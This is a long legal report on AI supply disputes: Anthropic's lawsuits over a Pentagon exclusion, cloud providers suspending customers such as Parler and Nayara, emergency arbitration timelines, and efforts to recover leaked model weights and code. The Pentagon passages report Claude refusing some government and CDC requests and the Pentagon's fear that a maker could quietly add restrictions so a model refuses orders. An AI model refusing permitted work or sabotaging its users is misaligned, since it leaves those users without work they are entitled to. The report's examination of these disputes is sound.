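She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That decision required the government to warn a company and let it answer before applying such a label, unless the government could show a particular need for haste. Five weeks later, in Anthropic's own case, a D.C. Circuit panel found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling the company of its exclusion and then letting it object.

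Section 4713 allows an agency head to delay notice for "an urgent national security interest". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael also emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. The phase-out alone doesn't disprove the urgency, since a department can urgently want to stop relying on a supplier and still need months to remove it, but the email is harder to reconcile with it.

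### How far the judges deferred

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the company's terms covered an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

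Lin had examined similar incidents and reached the opposite conclusion. When Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, one executive had asked a software vendor questions but did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Lin wrote that even with "maximum deference", she saw no articulable reason to suspect secret sabotage.

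The wording of the statutes explains some of the courts' disagreement. One covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the other covers "an adversary" who might sabotage one. An American supplier with awkward terms fits the first description more easily. But the courts also disagreed on the First Amendment, where they were applying the same law. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Anthropic did both in the same week, so the First Amendment question depends on which one motivated Hegseth, whose post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" as well as its terms.

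Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

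### The Pentagon's case for acting first

The government's best argument is that the Pentagon cannot check an AI model in advance the way it can check a weapon. At the July hearing, as Parloff reports, the government's lawyer compared Claude with a rifle, which the army can take apart to confirm that it matches the specification. An AI model's maker could add a restriction to any new version, perhaps without disclosing it, and the military might discover this only when the model refused an order in battle. A complaint to the supplier or a lawsuit would then come too late, so on this view the Pentagon has to act as soon as it stops trusting the supplier.

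Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander could hardly run an operation on those terms. Anthropic denied wanting any say over military decisions and said it had proposed contract language disclaiming any such role. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses.

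Anthropic's lawyer replied that every leading AI company's models are just as opaque, and that a real saboteur would have promised anything and then done the damage quietly. The Pentagon also tests each version before installing it and decides when to install it. Anthropic's refusal to change its terms was therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier quickly, but a poor reason to suspect sabotage. It was no reason to stop a civilian agency from using Claude, or to forbid a contractor from using it for unrelated work.

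### Who could use Claude after each ruling

| Customer | After the announcements of 27 February | After Lin's injunction | After the D.C. Circuit's rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Had to phase Claude out | Could keep it or drop it | Continued the phase-out |
| Contractors, on Pentagon work | Could not use Anthropic | Still could not, because of section 4713 | Still could not |
| Contractors, on other work | Could not, according to Hegseth | Could | Could |
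| Civilian agencies | Had to stop | Could | Could |
| Customers with no Pentagon work | Could | Could | Could |

The injunction mattered most to civilian agencies and to contractors' work for customers other than the Pentagon. By July most agencies were still working with Anthropic, and two had paused their contracts. The Pentagon's position barely changed. Its technology chief said after the March ruling that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. He was right about Pentagon work, because the section 4713 designation was still in force.

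The D.C. Circuit ruled five days before 30 September, when the Pentagon expected to finish removing Claude, so most of the removal would already have happened even if Anthropic had won. Lin's final judgment took effect faster than her first order because she refused a second seven-day delay. She refused it because the government had obeyed the injunction for five months without pointing to any harm.

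An injunction could stop the government from enforcing a ban, but neither court's orders recovered the business Anthropic lost in the first weeks. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled, some customers cancelled, and more than a hundred companies wrote to ask what the designation meant for them. Law firms told clients to prepare alternatives.

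The publicity also brought Anthropic some customers. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's app had risen to second place in the App Store, and the government cited the company's spring revenue growth. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

The government itself kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April, while the section 4713 designation was in force, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. Contractors had less freedom to choose. Some trade associations told Lin they didn't know whether the Pentagon would reject products that already contained code written by Claude. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the September ruling had left contractors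 more uncertain about what could get them excluded.

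## A cloud provider suspends a customer: Parler, Nayara and emergency arbitration

Pete Hegseth relied on two statutes to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. To suspend a customer, a cloud company, which rents out computers and storage over the internet, needs only the contract the customer accepted when it opened the account. The company can usually do this the same day without asking anyone, and the customer must then persuade a judge or arbitrator to order the service restored. Many AI developers face this risk because they train and run their models on rented machines and store the weights there.

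### Parler and Amazon, January 2021

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and new users rushed to Parler, which couldn't keep up with their posts. Parler later admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

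According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's ruling in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), AWS emailed Parler on Saturday 9 January that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday. Parler went offline that Sunday night and sued on Monday morning. It asked for a temporary restraining order without notice to AWS, but its lawyers left out the certificate Rule 65 requires describing their efforts to give notice. Judge Barbara Rothstein made them notify AWS first. She heard both sides by video on Thursday 14 January and refused the restraining order on 21 January.

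Rothstein ruled ten days after Parler filed, which is quick for a federal court, but AWS had suspended the service a few hours before the motion arrived. The motion complained of "a single day's notice" and still described the suspension as a threat. Because the service was already down, Parler could no longer argue for simply keeping it running. Rothstein had to decide whether to make AWS restart it, and judges are generally more reluctant to order that than to keep things as they are.

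The contract gave either side 30 days to fix a material breach before the other could end the agreement, and Parler argued that AWS owed it that time. But the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend Parler, and another let AWS suspend Parler immediately for a breach. Parler didn't deny that some of its users' posts broke AWS's rules, so Rothstein found that Parler was unlikely to win.

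AWS told the court that it had asked Parler to remove violent posts in the weeks before the suspension, had reviewed its plan for doing so and had suspended it only as a last resort. In a later complaint, Parler (2021) said that AWS had assured it two days before the notice that its handling of such posts was "okay". Rothstein didn't have to settle this disagreement, because AWS's right to suspend depended on the breach, not on any earlier warning.

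Lawyers disagreed about whether that was fair. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, one of the two commentators thought a 30-day clause ought to count for more than this. Goldman was less sympathetic. He pointed out that Parler had chosen to depend on a single supplier for something it couldn't do without, and that web hosts' contracts commonly contain such terms.

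### Why damages defeat an injunction, and then disappear

Parler also failed to show irreparable harm. Lost income rarely qualifies, since damages can cover it later, but the loss of the whole business can. The Ninth Circuit relied on that ground in 2019 when it upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, a small data company that depended on public LinkedIn profiles. Parler told Rothstein that it faced "extinction". She made no finding on whether it would go out of business, but she thought Parler had greatly weakened its claim of irreparable harm by conceding that damages could compensate for much of the harm.

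Parler's lawyer also told the judge that the company couldn't afford to litigate to a final judgment, according to Above the Law's *Judge Not Impressed By Parler's Attempt To Force Amazon* (2021). The argument has some force, because damages in three years are worth little to a company that runs out of money in three months. But a judge who accepted it freely would be giving poorer plaintiffs an easier test.

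Parler survived the suspension but recovered slowly. *Dead end for Parler*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that its website was back on the day of the ruling, but without the app or the social network. Its chief executive, John Matze, said that the site had relied heavily on Amazon's engineering and that the suspension had put off other suppliers. By Parler's own account, it was offline for more than a month and lost hundreds of millions of dollars in annual advertising revenue. Nobody tested those figures, and some users would probably have left anyway. But a month is a long time for a social network to be offline, because its users can quickly join another.

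A customer told to seek damages may already have signed most of them away. Under the current customer agreement, which AWS last updated in June 2026, AWS isn't liable for lost profits, lost customers or the "unavailability" of its services. Any remaining liability can't exceed what the customer paid for the services concerned in the previous 12 months. The customer may also have to keep paying fees during the suspension. So a judge can refuse an injunction because damages would be enough, even if the contract later leads an arbitrator to refuse them.

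The English Court of Appeal dealt with this gap in *AB v CD* in 2014. The owner of an online marketplace wanted to end a licence, and the licensee asked for an injunction to keep it in force until arbitrators had ruled. The licence excluded damages for lost profits and capped other damages. The court held that a judge could take those limits into account in deciding whether damages were an adequate remedy, and it granted the injunction. On this reasoning, the more a cloud company limits what it would have to pay, the easier it is for a customer to get an order against it.

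AWS has softened its terms since the Parler dispute. It can now suspend a customer for a breach only if it "reasonably" determines that the breach is material. It can terminate immediately on the same ground only if the problem can't be remedied or the customer hasn't remedied it within 30 days of suspension. Under these terms, Parler might have kept its contract, but it would still have gone offline the same night.

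Under its contract, AWS ordinarily keeps a departing customer's files for 30 days so that the customer can collect them, but it doesn't promise this to a customer it has terminated for cause. An AI developer whose only copy of its model weights is in such an account could lose the model as well as access to the machines.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025

Parler had broken its host's rules, but Nayara Energy lost its service because of foreign sanctions over its owners. Nayara runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India and more than 6,750 petrol stations, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in a new round of sanctions. Within ten days Microsoft had cut off its access to email, Teams accounts and cloud files.

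Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction, as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported. Nayara argued that Microsoft had acted only on its own reading of European law. It also said its licences were valid and Microsoft should have given notice, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions*.

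WorldECR (2025) reported that Nayara brought its petition under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act. The act lets a company that has agreed to arbitrate ask a judge for interim protection before any arbitrator is appointed.

On Monday 28 July Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice to Microsoft, calling on it to answer. Microsoft restored everything on Wednesday, shortly before the hearing. The judge did not rule on the suspension, although Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) described the outcome as a decision in the refiner's favour. He allowed Nayara to withdraw its petition and to return to court if the trouble recurred, explaining that he saw no reason to "keep this matter pending" once the service was back (Yadav, *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*, 2025).

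The approaching hearing probably hurried Microsoft, though the company may also have concluded that the sanctions didn't require it to cut Nayara off. Either way, the next Indian company in Nayara's position has no ruling to cite on whether an American supplier may apply European sanctions to it in India.

The harm is also hard to measure. Staff used email from the Indian company Rediff in the meantime, but they couldn't reach the old messages and files that Microsoft held. Nayara cut its refinery's output in those weeks, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, which were effects of the sanctions and not of losing Outlook. Once service returned, Nayara announced that its business had not been disrupted. That announcement, a few days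 after Nayara had asked for an urgent order, makes it harder for the next applicant to prove irreparable harm.

### AI companies that lost access

The best-documented case of an AI developer losing a supplier in this period involved access to a model and never reached a court. In June 2025 Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, lost nearly all of its direct capacity on Anthropic's Claude 3 models. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote publicly that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. OpenAI was then reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

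Windsurf bought what Claude access it could through other suppliers and asked some users to connect their own Anthropic accounts. In July OpenAI's purchase fell through and another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, which then regained full access to Claude. The cut-off lasted about six weeks, and the reason for it was gone before an ordinary lawsuit would have reached its first hearing on the merits. That August Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms, but kept some access open for safety testing. Neither Windsurf nor OpenAI sued.

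Suppliers can also suspend customers by mistake. *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) reports that Railway, which hosts other firms' software, blamed a major outage on Google Cloud wrongly marking its account as suspended. Railway isn't an AI developer, but its customers were in the same position as the users of any AI service that runs on someone else's cloud. They had no contract with Google, so they had no direct contract claim against it.

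An AI developer can lose computing power because of a dispute it isn't part of. In July 2026, plaintiffs asked a court to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre, alleging that SpaceX was running them without the required permits. The lawsuit didn't concern Anthropic's conduct, but TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reported that it could endanger part of a $45 billion contract between SpaceX and Anthropic.

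### What a large customer can negotiate

The biggest AI companies don't accept the standard terms. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI processors, can suspend an ordinary customer's reserved machines under its *Terms of Service* as soon as it discovers a violation. But its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI bars it from suspending the service except for a few listed reasons.

| | AWS standard agreement, June 2026 | CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI |
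|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible legal liability, suspected fraud, material breach, late payment or insolvency | A court or police order, a binding demand from a regulator, an agreed outage or an event beyond CoreWeave's control; the payment section contains a separate exception |
| Who judges | AWS, if it does so reasonably | Mostly outsiders, or both companies together |
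| Duties during suspension | None listed | Tell OpenAI at once, keep the suspension as short as possible and help OpenAI challenge a court or police order |
| Fees during suspension | The customer pays what AWS bills | OpenAI owes nothing for the lost service, unless its own breach was the sole cause of the order |
| Lost revenue | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions that include wilful misconduct and gross negligence |

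The contracts also treat government requests differently. AWS can terminate an account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", while CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI only for a legally binding order or demand. If an official asked both companies, without citing any law, to cut off a customer, AWS could do so under its standard terms, but CoreWeave would breach its contract if it cut off OpenAI. American officials made this kind of request to Anthropic in June 2026, before they sent the binding letter.

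A start-up doesn't have the bargaining power to get such terms. The terms also keep a cloud company from quickly stopping a dangerous model, because it can't suspend a customer on its own judgment. CoreWeave would have to wait for an order or treat the danger as an event beyond its control.

### Earlier law on switching off software from a distance

Suppliers disabled customers' computers remotely long before the cloud existed. In 1990 the cosmetics company Revlon was unhappy with the software that ran its warehouses and withheld payment from the supplier, a small Californian firm called Logisticon. One night that October Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. Two distribution centres stood idle for about three days, and Revlon said it had been unable to ship some $20 million of goods.

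Revlon sued and called the shutdown extortion. Logisticon compared it to repossessing goods that a buyer hasn't paid for. They settled, so no court decided which description was right. Logisticon's comparison is weak in one respect, because repossessing a car stops one person driving, while Logisticon stopped a business many times the size of the debt.

American lawmakers tried to write a rule for this in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law that its drafters approved in 1999 for the states to adopt. It allowed a supplier to disable licensed software remotely, which it called electronic self-help, but only on conditions:

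- The customer must have agreed separately to the term that allowed it.
- The supplier must give 15 days' notice, describe the breach and name someone the customer can contact.
- The supplier must not do it at all if it has reason to know that it will cause substantial injury to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public that affects outsiders.

If a customer used the notice period to warn the supplier how much damage a shutdown would cause, and the shutdown proved wrongful, the customer could recover those losses even if the contract excluded them. Courts also had to consider injunction requests promptly. These rules fix both of Parler's problems, because the customer can go to court before the shutdown and has a real claim for damages afterwards.

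Few customers benefited, because only Virginia and Maryland adopted the act. In 2002 the drafters changed the model text to forbid electronic self-help altogether. Under a separate section of the act, a supplier of services that customers reach over a network could cut off access after a material breach, with no 15-day wait. Cloud computing and most commercial AI are services of this kind. Laws restrict sudden disconnection in some other settings, such as telephone service and bankruptcy, but the ordinary cloud customer has to rely on its contract.

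### Emergency arbitration step by step

Many of those contracts now send disputes to arbitration instead of court. AWS uses the American Arbitration Association (AAA) for its American customers, the Singapore International Arbitration Centre for Malaysian customers, and arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris for Brazilian, Mexican and Turkish customers. Disputes with its Indian customers go to three arbitrators, with no institution to appoint an emergency arbitrator, so those customers would have to seek urgent relief from the courts in New Delhi, as Nayara did against Microsoft.

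The details of emergency arbitration vary, but the steps are much the same everywhere:

1. The customer applies to the institution, explains what order it wants and why it can't wait, and pays a fee. The ICC charges $40,000.
2. The institution checks that the contract allows the procedure and appoints one arbitrator. Singapore and Stockholm aim to do so within a day, and the ICC normally takes up to two.
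3. The arbitrator sets a timetable, takes written arguments and usually holds a hearing by video.
4. The arbitrator decides. The limit is 15 days after receiving the file under the ICC's 2021 rules, five days at the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce and 14 days in Singapore. The institutions can extend these limits.
5. The customer starts the ordinary arbitration if it hasn't already. The ICC allows ten days from the application and Stockholm 30 days from the decision.
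6. Once the full tribunal is in place, it can keep, change or cancel the order.

The AAA appoints an emergency arbitrator within one business day, who must set a schedule within two more business days. Its rules set no deadline for the decision. They also require the applicant to show immediate and irreparable loss, a test that Parler failed.

Singapore's arbitration centre added a faster stage in January 2025. Under its older rules, the other side learned of the application at once and had up to two weeks to defeat its purpose, for example by moving assets, according to Freshfields. A party can now ask for a "protective preliminary order" without telling the other side. If the centre's president accepts the request, the centre appoints an arbitrator within 24 hours, according to JD Supra's *Key Changes in the 2025 SIAC Arbitration Rules*. The arbitrator must rule within 24 hours of appointment,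 according to Wolters Kluwer's *SIAC Rules 2025*, so the whole stage takes about two days.

The party that wins the order must send the other side all the case papers within 12 hours of receiving it, according to the website International Arbitration, and must begin the arbitration itself within seven days of the application. The full emergency decision is still due within 14 days of the arbitrator's appointment, as Mondaq's *New Rules Same Robustness* notes.

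This would have been too slow for Parler, which had about a day between the email and the cut-off. It might also have been the wrong kind of order. SIAC's *Protective preliminary order application* (2025) covers an order directing a party "not to frustrate the purpose" of the measure the applicant is seeking. Such an order could stop a provider from deleting a customer's stored weights or going ahead with a suspension planned for next week. It is less suited to restoring a service that is already off.

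Suppose a cloud company suspends an AI developer that rents 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each. The developer would lose 100,000 × $2 × 24, or $4.8 million, of computing time a day, and $72 million over the ICC's 15 days.

| Route | Days until a decision | Computing time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, preliminary order | 2 | $9.6 million |
| Stockholm | 6 | $28.8 million |
| A federal court, at the speed of Parler's case | 10 | $48 million |
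| Singapore, full emergency decision | 15 | $72 million |
| ICC | 17 | $81.6 million |

The day counts for the four arbitration routes include the time to appoint an arbitrator and assume that the institution grants no extension. The dollar figures include only the rent. A developer halfway through training a model would also lose its place in the market, and might not find another 100,000 processors that month at any price.

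Under terms like those of AWS, the customer would probably recover little of this loss even if it won. The cap on damages wouldn't matter, because twelve months' rent is about $1.75 billion. But the terms also exclude damages for unavailability, and the only thing a wrongful suspension does is make the service unavailable. For a customer on these terms, nearly all the value of a case is therefore in the emergency order.

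In 2019, the ICC reviewed its first 80 applications for emergency arbitration and found that arbitrators had granted relief in fewer than a third.

### Making the other side obey

Most parties comply with an emergency arbitrator's order, partly because the full tribunal can later penalize them for disobeying. If a party does not comply, a court can enforce the order quickly. In October 2013 an emergency arbitrator ordered Yahoo to continue moving its search services in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's technology, a move Yahoo had wanted to postpone. A federal judge in New York confirmed the order the same month.

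Amazon fared much worse in India. It had invested in a company in the Future group, an Indian retailer, and objected when Future agreed to sell its shops to a rival, Reliance. On 25 October 2020, about three weeks after Amazon applied, an emergency arbitrator under the Singapore rules barred the sale. Future argued that an emergency arbitrator's order had no force in India, and the Supreme Court did not reject that argument until 6 August 2021, more than nine months later. Amazon's two legal wins did not keep Reliance out of the shops. By February 2022 Future had fallen behind on its rent, and Reliance, which had taken over many of the leases, began moving in.

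Amazon's opponent needed months to sell a business, whereas a cloud company can defy an order to restore a service by doing nothing, so each day of argument about enforcement works in its favour. Some countries have tried to make such orders easier to enforce. Since August 2025, English law has let emergency arbitrators give a party that disobeys a final warning, which a court can then enforce.

Courts can also act directly while an arbitration is pending. AWS's Brazilian and Mexican terms expressly allow the parties to seek interim measures in court until the tribunal exists. The American terms expressly preserve access to the courts only for intellectual property disputes, and they allow an arbitrator to grant an injunction. The Ninth Circuit, which covers AWS's home city of Seattle, held in 2010 that a judge may still preserve the status quo to keep the arbitration meaningful. An American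 customer could therefore ask both a court and an arbitrator for an injunction, but might spend the first few days arguing about which one should hear the request.

### Two faster tribunals

The Court of Arbitration for Sport has sent a special panel to the Olympic Games since 1996. Its rules call for a decision within 24 hours of an application, though its president can extend the time. The panel can decide this quickly because the arbitrators are already at the Games, the procedure is free, and athletes agree to it when they enter. Most cases also depend on one narrow question, such as whether an athlete may compete the next day.

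Its best-known case took longer than a day and shows how a fast tribunal can rule while facts remain uncertain. In February 2022 the Russian skater Kamila Valieva, aged 15, learned during the Beijing Games that she had failed a drug test taken in December. Russia's anti-doping agency suspended her and lifted the suspension a day later. The International Olympic Committee and others appealed. The panel did not decide whether she had doped, but on 14 February, the day before her individual event, it let her skate, partly because missing the event would have harmed her irreparably.

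The Olympic committee then held back the medals for the team event, which Valieva's team had won. In January 2024 the court disqualified her, and the gold went to the United States. The quick ruling had let her compete, a chance no one could have given back later, and the committee had delayed awarding medals that would have been hard to take back. A tribunal for cloud disputes could similarly restore a customer's service at once but forbid the customer to release a new model until the full hearing.

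Evidence in cloud disputes can take longer to assess. The Olympic panel can usually read the rule and the test result in an afternoon, but a cloud company that says a customer's agents are attacking other systems may have gigabytes of logs to support that claim. An arbitrator who can't assess them in 24 hours will tend to leave the service off.

Britain's building industry has a slower procedure with stronger legal force. Under the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, either side of a construction contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The case must reach the adjudicator within seven days, and the adjudicator then has 28 days to decide. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement replaces it. The loser has to pay before contesting the decision, and judges enforce decisions quickly even when the adjudicator may have been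 wrong. Parliament created this procedure because contractors were going bankrupt while waiting for money they were owed.

The act covers a contract to build a data centre but not a contract to rent the processors inside it. Its 35-day procedure would also be far too slow to help a suspended AI developer, which by then would have lost $168 million of computing time in the example above. The procedure works for builders because most of their disputes are about money, and a mistaken payment can be repaid later.

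Another part of the same act would help a cloud customer more. A builder who hasn't been paid may stop work, but only after giving at least seven days' notice with reasons. Parler had about a day, and Windsurf had less than five. Seven days would give a customer time to get an emergency ruling in Stockholm or Singapore before its service stopped. A cloud company would need an exception for emergencies, such as an attack in progress, and the parties would then argue about what counts as one.

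## Copied model weights and orders that arrive after the copy

When a cloud company restores a suspended account, the customer gets back its files and machines, though it has lost time and business. A court can't restore secrecy in the same way once someone has copied a model's weights. The new holder can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer can't shut it off.

At ten billion bits a second, the eight trillion bits in a one-terabyte file take 13 minutes and 20 seconds to copy. The original stays where it was, and the owner may not notice.

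Unauthorised use of a model on its developer's own servers is easier to end than use of copied weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported in April that the group had apparently gained access by guessing the model's location. A developer can block that kind of access, and the outsiders then have no model to run unless they also took the weights.

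### The LLaMA leak and takedown notices

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. On 3 March someone posted the models on the forum 4chan, The Verge Today reported. The post was a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove.

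The four models had 118 billion weights in total. At two bytes each, that is 236 gigabytes, which takes about five hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection. CyberScoop found the model easy to download through several torrents.

Meta responded with takedown notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains avoids liability for it, so most sites comply without a court order. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, gives a user about one business day to make the changes a notice asks for before it disables the page, according to its *DMCA Takedown Policy*. If the user formally objects, the site restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

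Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice on 20 March, 17 days after the leak. GitHub applied it to an entire network of 403 repositories (project pages) because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed in the same way. That made the model harder to find on GitHub but did not affect the torrents. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

A notice of this kind also depends on owning a copyright. It is unsettled whether model weights can be copyrighted, because American copyright protects human authorship and a training program sets the weights.

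Anthropic used the same procedure much faster in 2026, with worse side effects. On 31 March it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak contained no weights, but it included nearly 2,000 files, and people had copied it across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) gives the file's size as 59.8 megabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can transfer in about a twentieth of a second.

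Anthropic's notice reached GitHub that evening. It listed one repository and nearly 100 copies, but GitHub disabled a network of 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had deliberately published, Ars Technica reported. Anthropic then withdrew the notice for everything except the one repository and 96 copies, according to Analytics Insight, and GitHub restored the rest. Ars Technica still thought the company would struggle to contain the code.

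### xAI and its former engineer

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. AI companies increasingly rely on it because other intellectual-property law gives AI limited protection, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

The best-documented recent case concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted the logs. xAI says he admitted this in writing with his lawyer present. It later alleged that he had taken the entire source code of Grok, its AI model. A court trying to recover copied source code faces the same difficulty as one trying to recover copied weights.

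| Date, 2025 | Event | Days since the copying |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Li copies the files, according to xAI | 0 |
| 1 August | Li signs a statement that he has returned everything | 7 |
| 11 August | xAI finds the upload in its security logs and demands the files back | 17 |
| 18 August | Li agrees to let experts search his accounts and devices | 24 |
| 27 August | The FBI searches Li's home, car and hotel room | 33 |
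| 28 August | xAI sues | 34 |
| 2 September | Judge Rita Lin grants a temporary restraining order | 39 |

xAI took 17 days to detect the copying and another 17 to negotiate with Li and prepare its case. The court took five, over a holiday weekend. A judge who ruled within the hour would still have been more than a month late.

Lin, who later heard Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, made a far-reaching order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to:

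- surrender his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that experts could find and delete xAI's files
- supply the passwords, and help recover any he had forgotten
- list in writing every place where he had kept the files

The judge also barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that the files were gone. This gave xAI control over when he could start work. The federal trade-secret statute allows such orders only with evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. xAI's evidence was strong, and Li's lawyer conceded that the court would grant a restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

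The order bound Li and anyone acting with him, but it couldn't bind a stranger who had already obtained a copy independently. The criminal investigation also made the order harder to carry out. A list of every place he had stored the files could help prosecutors convict him, and the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The FBI had also taken three of his phones and several computers, so he couldn't hand those over.

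On 9 September, Lin ruled that Li had to give evidence but could refuse individual questions, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a running commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. She also let xAI start collecting evidence from third parties immediately. Storage companies may provide better evidence than a suspect, because their records can show who opened a file and when.

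xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging the theft. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 and again on 15 June, this time for good in her court. She held that asking job candidates about their past work doesn't amount to encouraging them to steal, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's early success had weakened this second case. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li, so he never started there, and xAI had little basis for claiming that OpenAI had used his files.

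### Taking the copy without warning

A warning gives the holder of a copy time to hide it. xAI emailed its demand on 11 August and says Li changed the password to the most important account the same day. He later said he couldn't remember the new one.

A company can avoid this by asking for a restraining order without notifying the other side. Juries.AI applied for one ex parte on the day it sued a former co-founder in November 2025, and the court granted it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*, 2025).

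The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 goes further by letting a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, send federal marshals to seize property without warning its holder. The applicant must show, among other things, that the holder would evade an ordinary order, actually has the secret and the property, and would destroy or hide them if warned. The court must hold a hearing within seven days of the order and, until then, keep any seized storage device off the internet unless both sides agree otherwise. Someone whose property the marshals wrongly seize can claim damages.

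These conditions fit a hard drive in a known flat but fit an online account badly. Taking the laptop doesn't close the account to anyone else who has the password, and the company storing the data usually isn't accused of taking it.

### Checking that a copy is gone

Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model it built unlawfully. Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, used customers' pictures to develop facial-recognition technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused it of misleading customers about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A settlement that the FTC finalized in May 2021 gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' facial data, and required it to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

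An inspector can confirm that a file is on a disk but can't rule out copies on other disks. Li signed a promise of this kind when he left xAI, and xAI found out about the upload only because its security software had recorded it. Its experts later searched his devices and found online accounts he hadn't mentioned. The threat of a perjury charge probably deters a company more than it deters one person acting alone, because a company can rarely hide a model without several employees knowing, and any of them might report it.

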